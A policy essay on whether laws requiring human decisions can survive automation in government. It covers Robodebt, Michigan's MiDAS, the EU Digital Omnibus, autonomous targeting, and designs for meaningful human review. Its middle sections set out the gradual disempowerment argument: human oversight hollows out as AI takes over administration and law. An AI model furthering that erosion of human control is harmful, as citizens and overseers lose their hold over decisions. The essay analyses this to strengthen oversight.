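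Much depends on how the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, interprets "meaningful". It opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes the new rules, together with looser limits on reusing personal data, as the largest departure from EU data protection law since Brexit.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

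The EU may move part of the way in the same direction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025) gives its immediate aim as making compliance cheaper while delivering the same objectives. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Article 22 would list the conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions, replacing people's right not to be subject to them. The firm also says that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

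The second change settles a dispute over the word "necessary". On a strict reading, the contract exception would almost never apply. A bank, for example, can hardly say it needs software to decide on a loan, since its employees used to make those decisions. The explanatory text in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) gives legal certainty as the reason for the clarification. It adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated options should use the least intrusive one, but this condition does not require comparing those options with a decision made by a person.

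The EU's data protection regulators, the EDPB and EDPS, replied in a joint opinion in February 2026, announced in their *Digital Omnibus* (2026). They supported simplification in general but wanted Article 22 to remain a prohibition in principle. According to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*, they feared that the new wording would soften the ban and asked for an explicit statement that individuals can still invoke the article. The wording matters because an organisation that ignores a prohibition is in breach even if nobody complains, and the *SCHUFA* judgment relied on reading Article 22 as a prohibition.

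Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, makes a stronger objection on behalf of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups. If necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, the company can justify automation by pointing to a business model that relies on it. A bank that has dismissed its loan officers would have a better case than one that has kept them. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, worries about people who find work through apps. The proposal would keep a separate EU directive that gives them a right to human review, but weaker GDPR rights could make it harder to get the information they need to challenge a decision.

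The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for it, according to the Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Brussels Times does not list Article 22 among the main changes in the national governments' negotiating position, so the amendment may be a lower priority for them than for the Commission.

The effect on public bodies would be small in any case, since they rely on the statutory exception rather than the contract one. The British reform gives agencies more freedom because they no longer need a specific exception for decisions that don't involve sensitive data.

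### Robodebt

Supporters of human-only requirements often cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who did not owe it. The scheme began with pilots in 2015 and recovered supposed benefit overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11.

The Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings people reported to it with what employers told the tax office. According to the official inquiry's overview, reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), staff used to review mismatches by hand. They handled about 20,000 cases a year and could ask an employer for pay records if the recipient had none. Under Robodebt, the department stopped gathering this evidence itself and told recipients to explain the mismatch. If they did not reply or could not find old payslips, it estimated their income by averaging. By late 2016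 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

Averaging took the year's earnings from the tax records and spread them evenly over 26 fortnights. Benefits, however, depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student works for half the year at A$1,000 a fortnight and claims nothing, then spends the other half out of work on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. She had no income while she was claiming, so she was entitled to the full A$500. Averaging gives a different answer (the benefit rates here are invented to keep the sums simple):

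average income = 13 × A$1,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight

benefit "due" = A$500 − 0.5 × (A$500 − A$100) = A$300

"debt" = 13 × (A$500 − A$300) = A$2,600

She has reported everything correctly and now owes A$2,600. The method works for someone who earns the same amount all year. But an expert witness to the inquiry, writing for Austaxpolicy, pointed out that many recipients work irregular hours and that students' academic year does not match the tax year.

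Recipients had trouble correcting the mistake. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how the debt had arisen and, during some periods, gave no telephone number. The temporary staff hired to handle enquiries didn't know enough to answer them. The department recovered money by cutting current benefits, sending debt collectors and taking tax refunds.

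The government could have asked Parliament to change the way benefits counted income. LSJ, the magazine of the New South Wales lawyers' society, reports that the Department of Social Services warned in early 2015 that the scheme might need new legislation. The cabinet proposal did not disclose how the scheme would use averaging, and the inquiry found the proposal misleading. The scheme went ahead without a change in the law.

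The government stopped raising debts solely on the basis of averaging in November 2019, nearly three years after heavy public criticism began, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. That month it also conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people.

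The government had collected about A$750 million of this, and in 2020 it promised refunds. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million after new evidence from the inquiry.

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* lists the commission's main recommendations on automation: a consistent legal framework, a clear path to review, plain explanations on departmental websites, and publication of the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.

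The government accepted the inquiry's recommendations, some only in principle, and in late 2024 it began consulting on a legal framework for automated decisions. A separate privacy reform requires organisations to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. Section 6A, which deems a computer's decision to be the Secretary's, remained in law after Robodebt. It could not have made the scheme lawful, because a decision without a legal basis is unlawful whether the Secretary or a computer makes it.

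### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' records with information from employers and sent a questionnaire when the two disagreed. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming. If claimants did not answer within about ten days, or gave an answer that MiDAS treated as an admission, it found that they had committed fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

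Ho and colleagues report that the system accused nearly 40,000 applicants, with an error rate of 93%. The two figures appear to come from different counts. The agency first reviewed about 22,000 findings that the computer had made alone, and reversed 93% of them. Robert Charette, writing in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, gave fuller figures for the period up to August 2015:

| How the agency reached the finding of fraud | Cases | Share that were wrong |
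|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency stopped relying on the computer alone in 2015, after claimants and a trade union sued. It refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a separate case.

### Whether a person would have prevented the damage

The Michigan figures come closest to a comparison of a failing system with and without staff. The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, so people seem to have caught many mistakes. But staff were still involved in nearly 10,000 wrong accusations. The comparison is rough because the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, and the cases that reached staff may have been harder or easier than the others.

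Many of the errors that got past the staff came from the rules. Claimants who sued said that the system spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual earnings, which made it look as if he had hidden income in weeks when he earned nothing. An employee who accepted that calculation would also have found fraud. She could have prevented the mistake by calling the employer, but an approval rule would not have required her to call.

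Robodebt shows the same thing more clearly, because people applied the faulty method before the computer did. In the scheme's first year, before the online platform opened in September 2016, compliance officers followed instructions to calculate debts by averaging. A human-only requirement would have left those instructions in place. Raymond Sun, a commercial lawyer quoted by IDM, summed up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." That summary fits the loss of manual review, but it fits the first year poorly because officers were already calculating the debts.

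Human judgment did identify the problem at the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, where Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. He had legal training, independence from the department and time to examine the method, so his involvement was meaningful, as a compliance officer's seldom was. The tribunal did not publish his rulings, and the department neither appealed against them nor stopped averaging. Carney could cancel the debts in front of him, but he had no power to stop the scheme.

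In both schemes, the most valuable human work was finding out what a person had earned in the relevant weeks. Keeping that work would have prevented much of the damage, but staff would have handled far fewer cases and projected savings would have been lower. Restoring only the final human approval would have prevented much less. The more basic fault was the policy of treating a mismatch as a debt or a fraud unless the person could prove otherwise. Automation made this policy far more harmful by applying it to hundreds of thousands of people whose cases caseworkers would never have reached.

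### A cycle or a few famous cases

These two failures are weak evidence of a regular cycle in which governments remove human checks, suffer a scandal and put the checks back. Neither began with a legislature openly relaxing a human-only requirement. In Australia, the law already let computers decide, and the department dropped its manual review by changing its own practice. Only Michigan clearly restored a human decision afterwards. Australia abandoned the averaging method, and the Commission wanted better rules for automation, not an end to it.

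Many relaxations have lasted. Germany's automated tax assessments and the American exemption for computer-calculated penalties remain in force, and Sweden has expressly allowed agencies to decide automatically since 2018. Some restrictions have also returned without a scandal. Congress's pandemic waiver of the merit staffing rule for unemployment offices lapsed in 2021 because it had an end date. In American food assistance, federal officials tightened the rules on outside staff after the failures in Texas and Indiana, then loosened them again over the following years. That is closer to a cycle of relaxing and restoring rules, but it involved human workers rather than automated systems.

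A relaxation can last even if the system works poorly. Robodebt became a scandal because it sent bills to people who knew they had done nothing wrong, and some of them found lawyers. A program that wrongly refuses one claim in thirty sends no bills, and most of the people it refuses will never learn that the same thing happened to others. Governments restore human checks after failures that are large, visible and expensive to defend in court, so a system with a modest error rate could run for decades before anyone proposes bringing caseworkers back.

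## Whether human-only requirements can last if AI decides better

Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system were easy to condemn because they were so often wrong. A human-only requirement is harder to defend against software that makes fewer mistakes than the staff do, since anyone who insists on the human step then has to justify the extra errors. Some researchers doubt that such requirements can survive this. In steps, the argument for erosion is:

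1. AI makes decisions more cheaply than officials and, by the available measures, better.
2. An organisation that keeps a human step pays for it in money, delay or errors.
3. Organisations that pay this price can work around the rule.
4. The people who would enforce the rule are too weak to stop them.
5. So the human step survives on paper, but the human no longer affects the result.

### Gradual disempowerment

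*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of this argument, which also covers the economy and culture. People influence a government deliberately, by voting and protesting, but also because it needs them. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, clerks and soldiers has to keep them educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than elections to keep governments in line with what people want. The dependence is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it.

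If AI came to supply most of the revenue, administration and force, governments' dependence on their citizens would fade. Those who make this argument compare such governments to states that live on oil income and can therefore listen less to their citizens. Political scientists dispute how strong that effect is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that growing oil wealth had not generally made governments more authoritarian over the long run.

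This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Governments adopt AI to keep up with other states, to run their offices more cheaply and to control them more closely, since software replaces officials who might take bribes or object on principle. At the extreme, people would still vote but could no longer influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues call an existential catastrophe. What they write about approval steps could be right even if that never happens.

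They do recommend laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. Such laws give up some of the value AI offers, and the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to get around them. If only one country enforced them, it could also lose ground to others.

They add that human review may come to depend on more AI. In the welfare office, this could happen through a series of reasonable purchases. The software writes a long assessment of each claim, so the office buys a second program to summarise them for caseworkers. An auditor who cannot reread thousands of files uses a third to pick out suspicious ones. Claimants appeal with letters written by chatbots, and the tribunal uses a model to sort them. A person still signs at every stage but sees only what a program has selected.

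This would matter less if the programs made unrelated mistakes, because one would catch what another missed. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, gives some reason to doubt that they do. Three models graded AI-written legal reasoning from three different set-ups, and each model ranked the set-ups in the same order. Their agreement reflected a pattern the models shared rather than the judgment of the human graders. An agency that used one model to check another could therefore find that the two often agreed without learning much about whether they were accurate.

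*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions which treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck will rationally remove it. In the paper's simulations, safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35. Those figures come from the model's assumptions, not from data on real institutions, so they only illustrate the argument.

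### How well AI decides legal and administrative cases

The strongest evidence is on whether models apply clear rules consistently. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy for the defendant, which had slightly influenced the judges. In a 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner, a law professor, described a further experiment in which judges and models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

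Posner does not conclude that models should replace judges. He observed that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. Consistency may not be an improvement where a legal standard depends on what is "reasonable". *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared how people and models answered questions about reasonableness. People's answers varied widely, while the models' answers clustered tightly, though often within the range of human opinion. A model could therefore give a defensible answer every time and still hide a disagreement that judges would otherwise have had to debate.

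Assessments of written legal work depend heavily on who marks it. Respondents in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) rated chatbots above human experts on key aspects of drafting a judgment. Polish judges were much less impressed by models that attempted the qualifying exam for the country's National Appeal Chamber. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 reached up to 88.4% accuracy when it could retrieve legal texts, and over 97% when it only had to extract details such as dates and parties. But on substantive legal reasoning, accuracy across the models averaged below 40%. The examiners worried that fluent writing would lead inexperienced lawyers to accept bad arguments. The European human rights study supports their concern, because how thoroughly a model reasoned barely correlated (0.08) with whether it predicted the court's decision.

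There is less evidence on welfare agencies. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), models ranked households for homelessness services, and their rankings were no better than existing scoring tools at predicting which households caseworkers had helped. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that language models alone cannot reproduce how child welfare caseworkers reach decisions, which involves repeated discussion and set procedures. Both studies measure the models against caseworkers. A model that disagrees with a caseworker may be right, and matching the caseworker's decisions would not prove that families fared better.

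None of these studies compared a current model with an agency's staff on the same real claims and had someone independent count the mistakes. Several used models from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models do far better on general tests of mathematics and programming, so the older failures are a poor guide to what AI can do now. But those tests do not measure how often a model would wrongly refuse a disability claim. The claim that AI decides better is most plausible for decisions that follow from records somebody can check, and it remains mostly a guess for judgments about hardship or a child's safety.

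### Agencies without competitors

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to those that do not. Most government agencies are monopolies, so they cannot lose business this way. A claimant cannot take her claim to a faster welfare office, and a slow office doesn't go bankrupt. Instead, the human step increases the office's spending and backlog.

Suppose an agency decides a million claims a year and a caseworker spends 15 minutes on each. This takes 250,000 hours, or about 150 full-time employees. If the software alone would be right in two more cases out of every hundred, the human step also causes 20,000 extra wrong decisions a year. A legislature that values the human step can keep funding the staff and accepting the errors indefinitely, but a company might not last long if its rivals had dropped the step.

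But legislatures are often unwilling to pay. *The Promises and Perils* attributes the spread of language models in public agencies to the same austerity that produced earlier algorithmic tools, and notes similar rhetoric in the Canadian government's announcement of a partnership with the AI company Cohere. If an agency dismisses caseworkers because it expects software to replace them, the human step becomes harder to restore.

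AI can also add to human decision-makers' workload when the parties before them use it. In *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) identify three obstacles to better AI making legal help cheaper. One is that success in an adversarial system is relative, so a tool that both sides use may not leave either better off. If claimants and agencies both write their submissions with AI, a tribunal may receive more and longer documents with no more judges to read them. The tribunal would then be under pressure to automate even if people had no more genuine grievances than before.

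### Whether law can resist the pressure

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) accepts that competition will push organisations to replace people with AI. If AI becomes better at running regulatory programmes or distributing welfare benefits, governments will have to decide how much performance they would give up to keep people involved. Caputo thinks law will be a key way to make commitments to human involvement last. The paper does not work out how law would do this. It is mainly about similarities between how judges interpret law and how researchers get AI to follow human values.

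A human-only requirement may last if the law binds all competitors. A bank that must have a person approve each loan is at a disadvantage only if other banks don't have to. Courts can also discourage workarounds by voiding the results, as the Tax Court did when it cancelled penalties that no supervisor had approved in time. Both approaches depend on people being able to detect violations and bring cases, which is often possible for taxpayers but usually not for benefit claimants.

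AI might strengthen claimants' position. Caputo imagines AI agents that take part in public proceedings for people who have no time to attend. A similar agent could read a refused claimant's file and find a letter that nobody considered. But rules against practising law without a licence, another obstacle Curl and colleagues describe, may keep such tools from the people who need them most.

The more basic disagreement is over who will interpret the law. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will come to draft legislation and decide cases, until people cannot follow the rules that govern them without its help. On that view, the law would weaken along with the human-only requirements it is supposed to protect. Caputo is more hopeful and suggests that a model could check whether a judge's ruling follows from precedent. Caputo writes that letting the model decide cases itself would be the "obvious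 final stage", though there might be "representational or humanistic reasons" to keep human judges. A society that found those reasons convincing would have to make human judges a legal requirement while people still controlled the courts.

Enforcement also depends on people staying alert. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 experts, reports that people review AI agents' output less critically as the agents prove useful, and gradually hand over authority without meaning to. If so, better software will weaken human review even where nobody wants to evade the rule.

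### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect these changes to take much longer than the erosion argument suggests. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet. As Jotwell explains their view, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Most generative AI advances so far are inventions. Diffusion takes far longer because organisations have to change how they work. According to a summary on an Aalborg University course page, they conclude that AI's effects will unfold gradually over decades and that existing institutions are sufficient to maintain human control.

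*Federal Courts’ AI Adoption Data Reveals a Legal SaaS Market Gap* (Mecke, 2026) cites a survey of 112 US federal judges in which 22.4% used AI at least weekly in their work and 38.4% had never used any of the listed tools. But 41.7% reported having no official policy on AI use, so adoption may be slow and still be ahead of official policy.

Slow adoption of AI is also weaker evidence than it seems that human-only requirements will last. According to 4o4 AI's *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, the remaining obstacle that Curl and colleagues identify is required human involvement. If such requirements are partly why adoption is slow, slow adoption cannot show that they will last. The blogger oliviahelens adds in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a gradual start does not prove AI will keep behaving like past technologies. Agencies can also move quickly under pressure, as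 Wisconsin did with its unemployment backlog.

Delay is still valuable, because a legislature with twenty years to learn from mistakes can revise its rules several times. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject technological determinism, arguing in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a technology's social effects emerge from how people use it and are hard to predict from the technology alone. This is a fair criticism of the erosion argument, which relies on a quick inference from organisations' incentives to their behaviour.

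### Weapons and targets

Armies do have direct rivals. If one side can find and strike a target in seconds, an opponent who waits for a person to approve each shot may lose the battle, and a legislature cannot make up for the delay with a larger budget.

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

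The department's thinking on targeting is moving further from individual approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished doctrine approved in April 2026. According to the doctrine, humans initiate actions in current systems, but in future systems AI would initiate them while humans monitor. In Baum and Laux's terms, the human would change from a gate to a switch. The doctrine says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems, though it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be accurate, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine a possible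 future.

In June 2026, President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons (Formosa Deportiva, *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*). Any update has to deal with the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). Congress may add its own limits. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

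The best-known account of hurried approval comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

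The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law. Outsiders cannot check either account against the army's records. The army's description of its rules could be accurate even if some officers spent 20 seconds on a target, because a duty to examine each target independently does not set a minimum time.

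The Gaza reports also complicate the idea that rivalry drives the change. Hamas had no comparable system that the army needed to outpace. Abraham's sources said commanders kept demanding more targets, a pressure closer to the welfare office's problem of too many files.

### Nuclear launch and other rare decisions

Nuclear powers have been more willing to promise human control. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

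These commitments to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans are policy statements that no inspector verifies, and a future leader could withdraw them. But this rule takes much less staff time to keep than one covering benefit claims, because it covers far fewer decisions. If a person needs an hour for each decision, ten decisions a year take ten hours and a million take the working time of about 600 people. A launch decision also has a known decision-maker, and a government could hardly delegate it to software without many senior officers knowing. Each country has its own reasons to fear an accidental launch by the other. Missile submarines that can survive a first strike reduce the need to answer within minutes, so speed matters less than on a battlefield.

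Rarity seems to do more than seriousness to keep humans making a decision. Choosing whom to bomb is about as serious as a decision can be, yet Abraham's sources described approving targets in seconds because there were so many. Both the seriousness of the decisions and their manageable number counted in the *Adams* ruling on detention without trial.

When a decision is rare, nobody gets much practice at it or can measure an error rate, and the person who decides may still depend on software for the facts. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. He expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. If an AI system had combined the satellite and radar data into one confident warning, he might have had much less reason to doubt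 it. The American commitment at least addresses this problem, since it covers "informing" the president as well as carrying out the order.

### Officials who can refuse

More accurate AI would remove only one of the reasons for requiring a human. Posner wants a person to settle close cases even when the result is no better than a coin toss: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Sahoo would reserve some important choices for people, whether or not they choose better than AI, because societies that stop practising deliberation lose the ability to do it.

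One reason to require human decisions is that officials can refuse unlawful orders, and more accurate AI weakens this reason the least. A machine that carries out an unlawful order perfectly is more dangerous than one that makes mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues note that soldiers and police can refuse to act against the public, and that governments will find AI attractive partly because it does not challenge authority out of conviction. A government may therefore want to remove the human step even when doing so saves no money.

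An official's refusal can matter even when it does not stop an order. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox. But the two refusals had made the order a public scandal, a warning the public would not have had from software that accepted the instruction. Within two weeks the government had appointed a new special prosecutor.

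Officials can also refuse lawful orders. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences because she objected to same-sex marriage, and a judge jailed her for contempt. More often officials comply, as most of the staff who calculated Robodebt debts did. A right to refuse therefore offers only occasional protection, and someone else has to judge whether each refusal was justified.

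The protection also depends on how many people a government needs to carry out a decision. A minister who wants to unlawfully cut off a district's benefits has far more people to persuade or replace if 500 caseworkers must each approve refusals than if five supervisors approve the software's refusals in batches. Both arrangements can satisfy a rule that a human must approve each refusal. If a manager can transfer a reluctant supervisor's queue to a colleague the same afternoon, her objection may not even delay the refusal letters.

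## How to design requirements that hold up under pressure

If a statute requires only that a human approve each refusal, the agency can choose how many reviewers there are, how long they have and what they see. A drafter who wants the human review to hold up under pressure has to specify these in the rule. She first has to decide which decisions need a human, because few agencies can review every decision carefully.

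### What to reserve

The simplest choice is to reserve every case for a human. This suits rare, grave decisions, such as detaining someone without trial, because a senior official has time to read each file, but it works badly for mass decisions. The welfare office in the earlier example had about 28 minutes for each of its 300 weekly claims, and with 3,000 claims it would have less than three.

A legislature can instead reserve for humans the decisions that hurt people and the cases that fit the rules badly. Software could then approve a straightforward claim alone, while a caseworker decided every refusal and every claim that the software, the claimant or a member of staff had marked as unusual. The definition of a refusal needs to include awards that are too small, which are partial refusals, and claims that are in effect refused because the agency closes them over a missing document or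 leaves them undecided for months. Otherwise, an agency can keep a case away from its caseworkers by giving the outcome another name. Approval can also be the harmful decision, as when police ask for a warrant to search someone's home.

Officials can also control the rules a system applies instead of its individual results. Somebody would have to approve the income formula, the score at which the system refuses a claim, and every later change to either. There are few such decisions and each affects thousands of people, so careful review takes little time per claimant. Robodebt's misleading cabinet proposal showed that whoever approves a rule needs worked examples of its effects. The agency should also publish the rule so that outsiders can test it on their own cases. A machine-learning model has no written rule, so officials can approve only its test results and threshold. A supplier's update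 can change the model's results while the threshold stays the same, so the law should treat an update as a rule change.

Green suggests choosing by how much human discretion the decision needs and by whether open and rigorous testing has shown the algorithm to be reliable, with a higher standard where mistakes do more harm.

| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm not shown to be reliable | Mainly or only humans, with an algorithm where research shows that it helps | Only humans |
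| Algorithm shown to be reliable | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only humans, with an algorithm where research shows that it helps |

Green thinks too much human involvement could make decisions worse when the algorithm is reliable and the decision needs little discretion. Checking whether someone's income is below a limit, for example, needs almost no discretion, so reliable software could do it alone if accuracy were the only aim. But a legislature may also want caseworkers who can refuse an unlawful order.

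For benefit claims, a sensible combination is to let only caseworkers refuse claims or decide unusual cases, let only named officials change the rules, and let software approve the remaining claims. Where a wrong approval can endanger a third person or deprive them of liberty, a human should decide approvals too.

### Designing the human step

An office can reduce anchoring on the software's answer by having the caseworker read the claim and record whether she would pay it before she sees the software's proposal. Green lists this among promising ideas that need more testing. It also takes time, because the caseworker does most of the work the software was meant to save. An office without enough staff time to do this for every refusal could ask for a first judgment only on the question that settles most claims, such as monthly income, or only on a random tenth of the files.

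The law can protect the time this takes by limiting caseloads:

cases per week = hours available for review ÷ hours a proper review takes

If a caseworker has 30 hours a week for files and a proper review takes 40 minutes, the ceiling is 45 files a week. The office should estimate the review time by timing experienced staff on real claims, not by working backwards from its budget. A ceiling is better than a minimum time for each file, because simple cases take less time and staff can leave a file open while they do something else.

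The caseworker also needs evidence that did not come from the software, as the staff in Allegheny County had. In the welfare office, this means the claimant's own letters and bank statements, not only a summary, and the authority to telephone her or her employer. It would also help to list every document in the file and mark those the software had not cited. The caseworker would then more easily notice that nobody had considered the claimant's letter about her one-off payment.

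Finally, disagreeing with the software should be no harder than agreeing with it. An office could ask for a short reason in both cases, which Allegheny County did not do. It could also forbid managers to evaluate caseworkers by how often they agree with the software. If a manager takes a file from a caseworker who would not approve it, the objection should stay in the file for the next caseworker to see. Some overrides will be mistaken or prejudiced, so Green wants agencies to track them, for example to check for racial disparities.

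Some of these measures have stronger support than others. Experiments support the first judgment, and at least the Allegheny case supports the value of independent evidence. The argument for caseload ceilings rests mostly on arithmetic, along with the finding that people correct fewer of an AI system's mistakes when correction takes more effort. That does not prove that a caseworker with 45 files catches more mistakes than one with 90, but an office could test this by giving its teams different caseloads. Protection for overriding is a proposal based on what officials stand to lose. Training is the easiest measure to put into a statute, but it is not enough on its own.

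### Testing reviewers with known mistakes

An office can test its reviewers with seeded errors. It takes closed claims on which experienced officials agree, attaches a wrong proposal to each, and mixes them with the real files. The reviewers know that the office runs such tests but not which files are tests, and the office stops any letter from a test file before it goes out.

Suppose a caseworker catches 35 of 50 seeded errors. Her catch rate is 35 ÷ 50, or 70%, but 50 files are a small sample and her true rate could be well above or below that. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, uses the catch rate p, the number of tests n, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

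(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If a reviewer makes 35 catches in 50 tests, the interval for her catch rate runs from about 56% to 81%. If the law required a rate of at least 60%, this test could not establish whether she met it. With 140 catches in 200 tests, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

A caseworker who received two test files a week would need about six months to complete 50. A team of ten, each working at that rate, would need less than three weeks, so the method is much better for judging an office than for judging one person. Disciplining someone over a few missed test files would be unfair and would teach staff to look for test files instead of reading claims.

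The catch rate is most useful when combined with the software's error rate. If the software proposes 1,000 refusals and 100 are wrong, an office that catches 70% of the errors still wrongly refuses 30 people. At the two ends of the interval, it would wrongly refuse about 19 or 44. The office also has to include correct refusals in the test, because a caseworker who overturned every refusal would catch every seeded error.

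A test designer who knows that the software miscounts one-off payments will plant that mistake, but the test will not show whether reviewers catch mistakes nobody has thought of. Reviewers may also read more carefully because they know that tests are coming. This helps claimants, but the measured rate at which reviewers catch errors may not last if the tests stop.

The US tax agency, the IRS, has used a related method for decades. Ho and colleagues recount that GAO, Congress's audit agency, tested the IRS's telephone helpline in the 1970s and found about 87% of the answers correct. The IRS often disputed GAO's methods in later audits, and in 1988 it started its own programme of test calls, which GAO then checked. The programme still runs, and the IRS reported 91.4% accuracy on tax law questions in 2023. These calls test whether staff know the answer, not whether they notice when a machine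 gets it wrong. Airport screening comes closer to testing the latter, since some X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons into scans of real bags. The IRS example still shows that a large agency can keep testing its own staff for more than thirty years.

### Money, waivers and lawsuits

A legislature that requires a human step without funding it can leave people worse off than if it had required nothing. Applicants for food assistance in Missouri had to be interviewed, but the state agency had so few staff that many could not arrange an interview, and the agency denied their applications for missing it. Applicants sued, and a district court ordered monitoring of the agency's progress in offering interviews and answering calls on time.

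The legislature could tie funding to the caseload ceiling, so that the agency gets money for another caseworker for every 45 extra refusals a week. This would still fail in a sudden surge, because new staff need weeks of training. The statute should therefore specify what happens when claims exceed the ceiling. The agency might pay claimants provisionally until a caseworker can decide, which would cost money when some turn out not to qualify. Or it might get a waiver of the human step.

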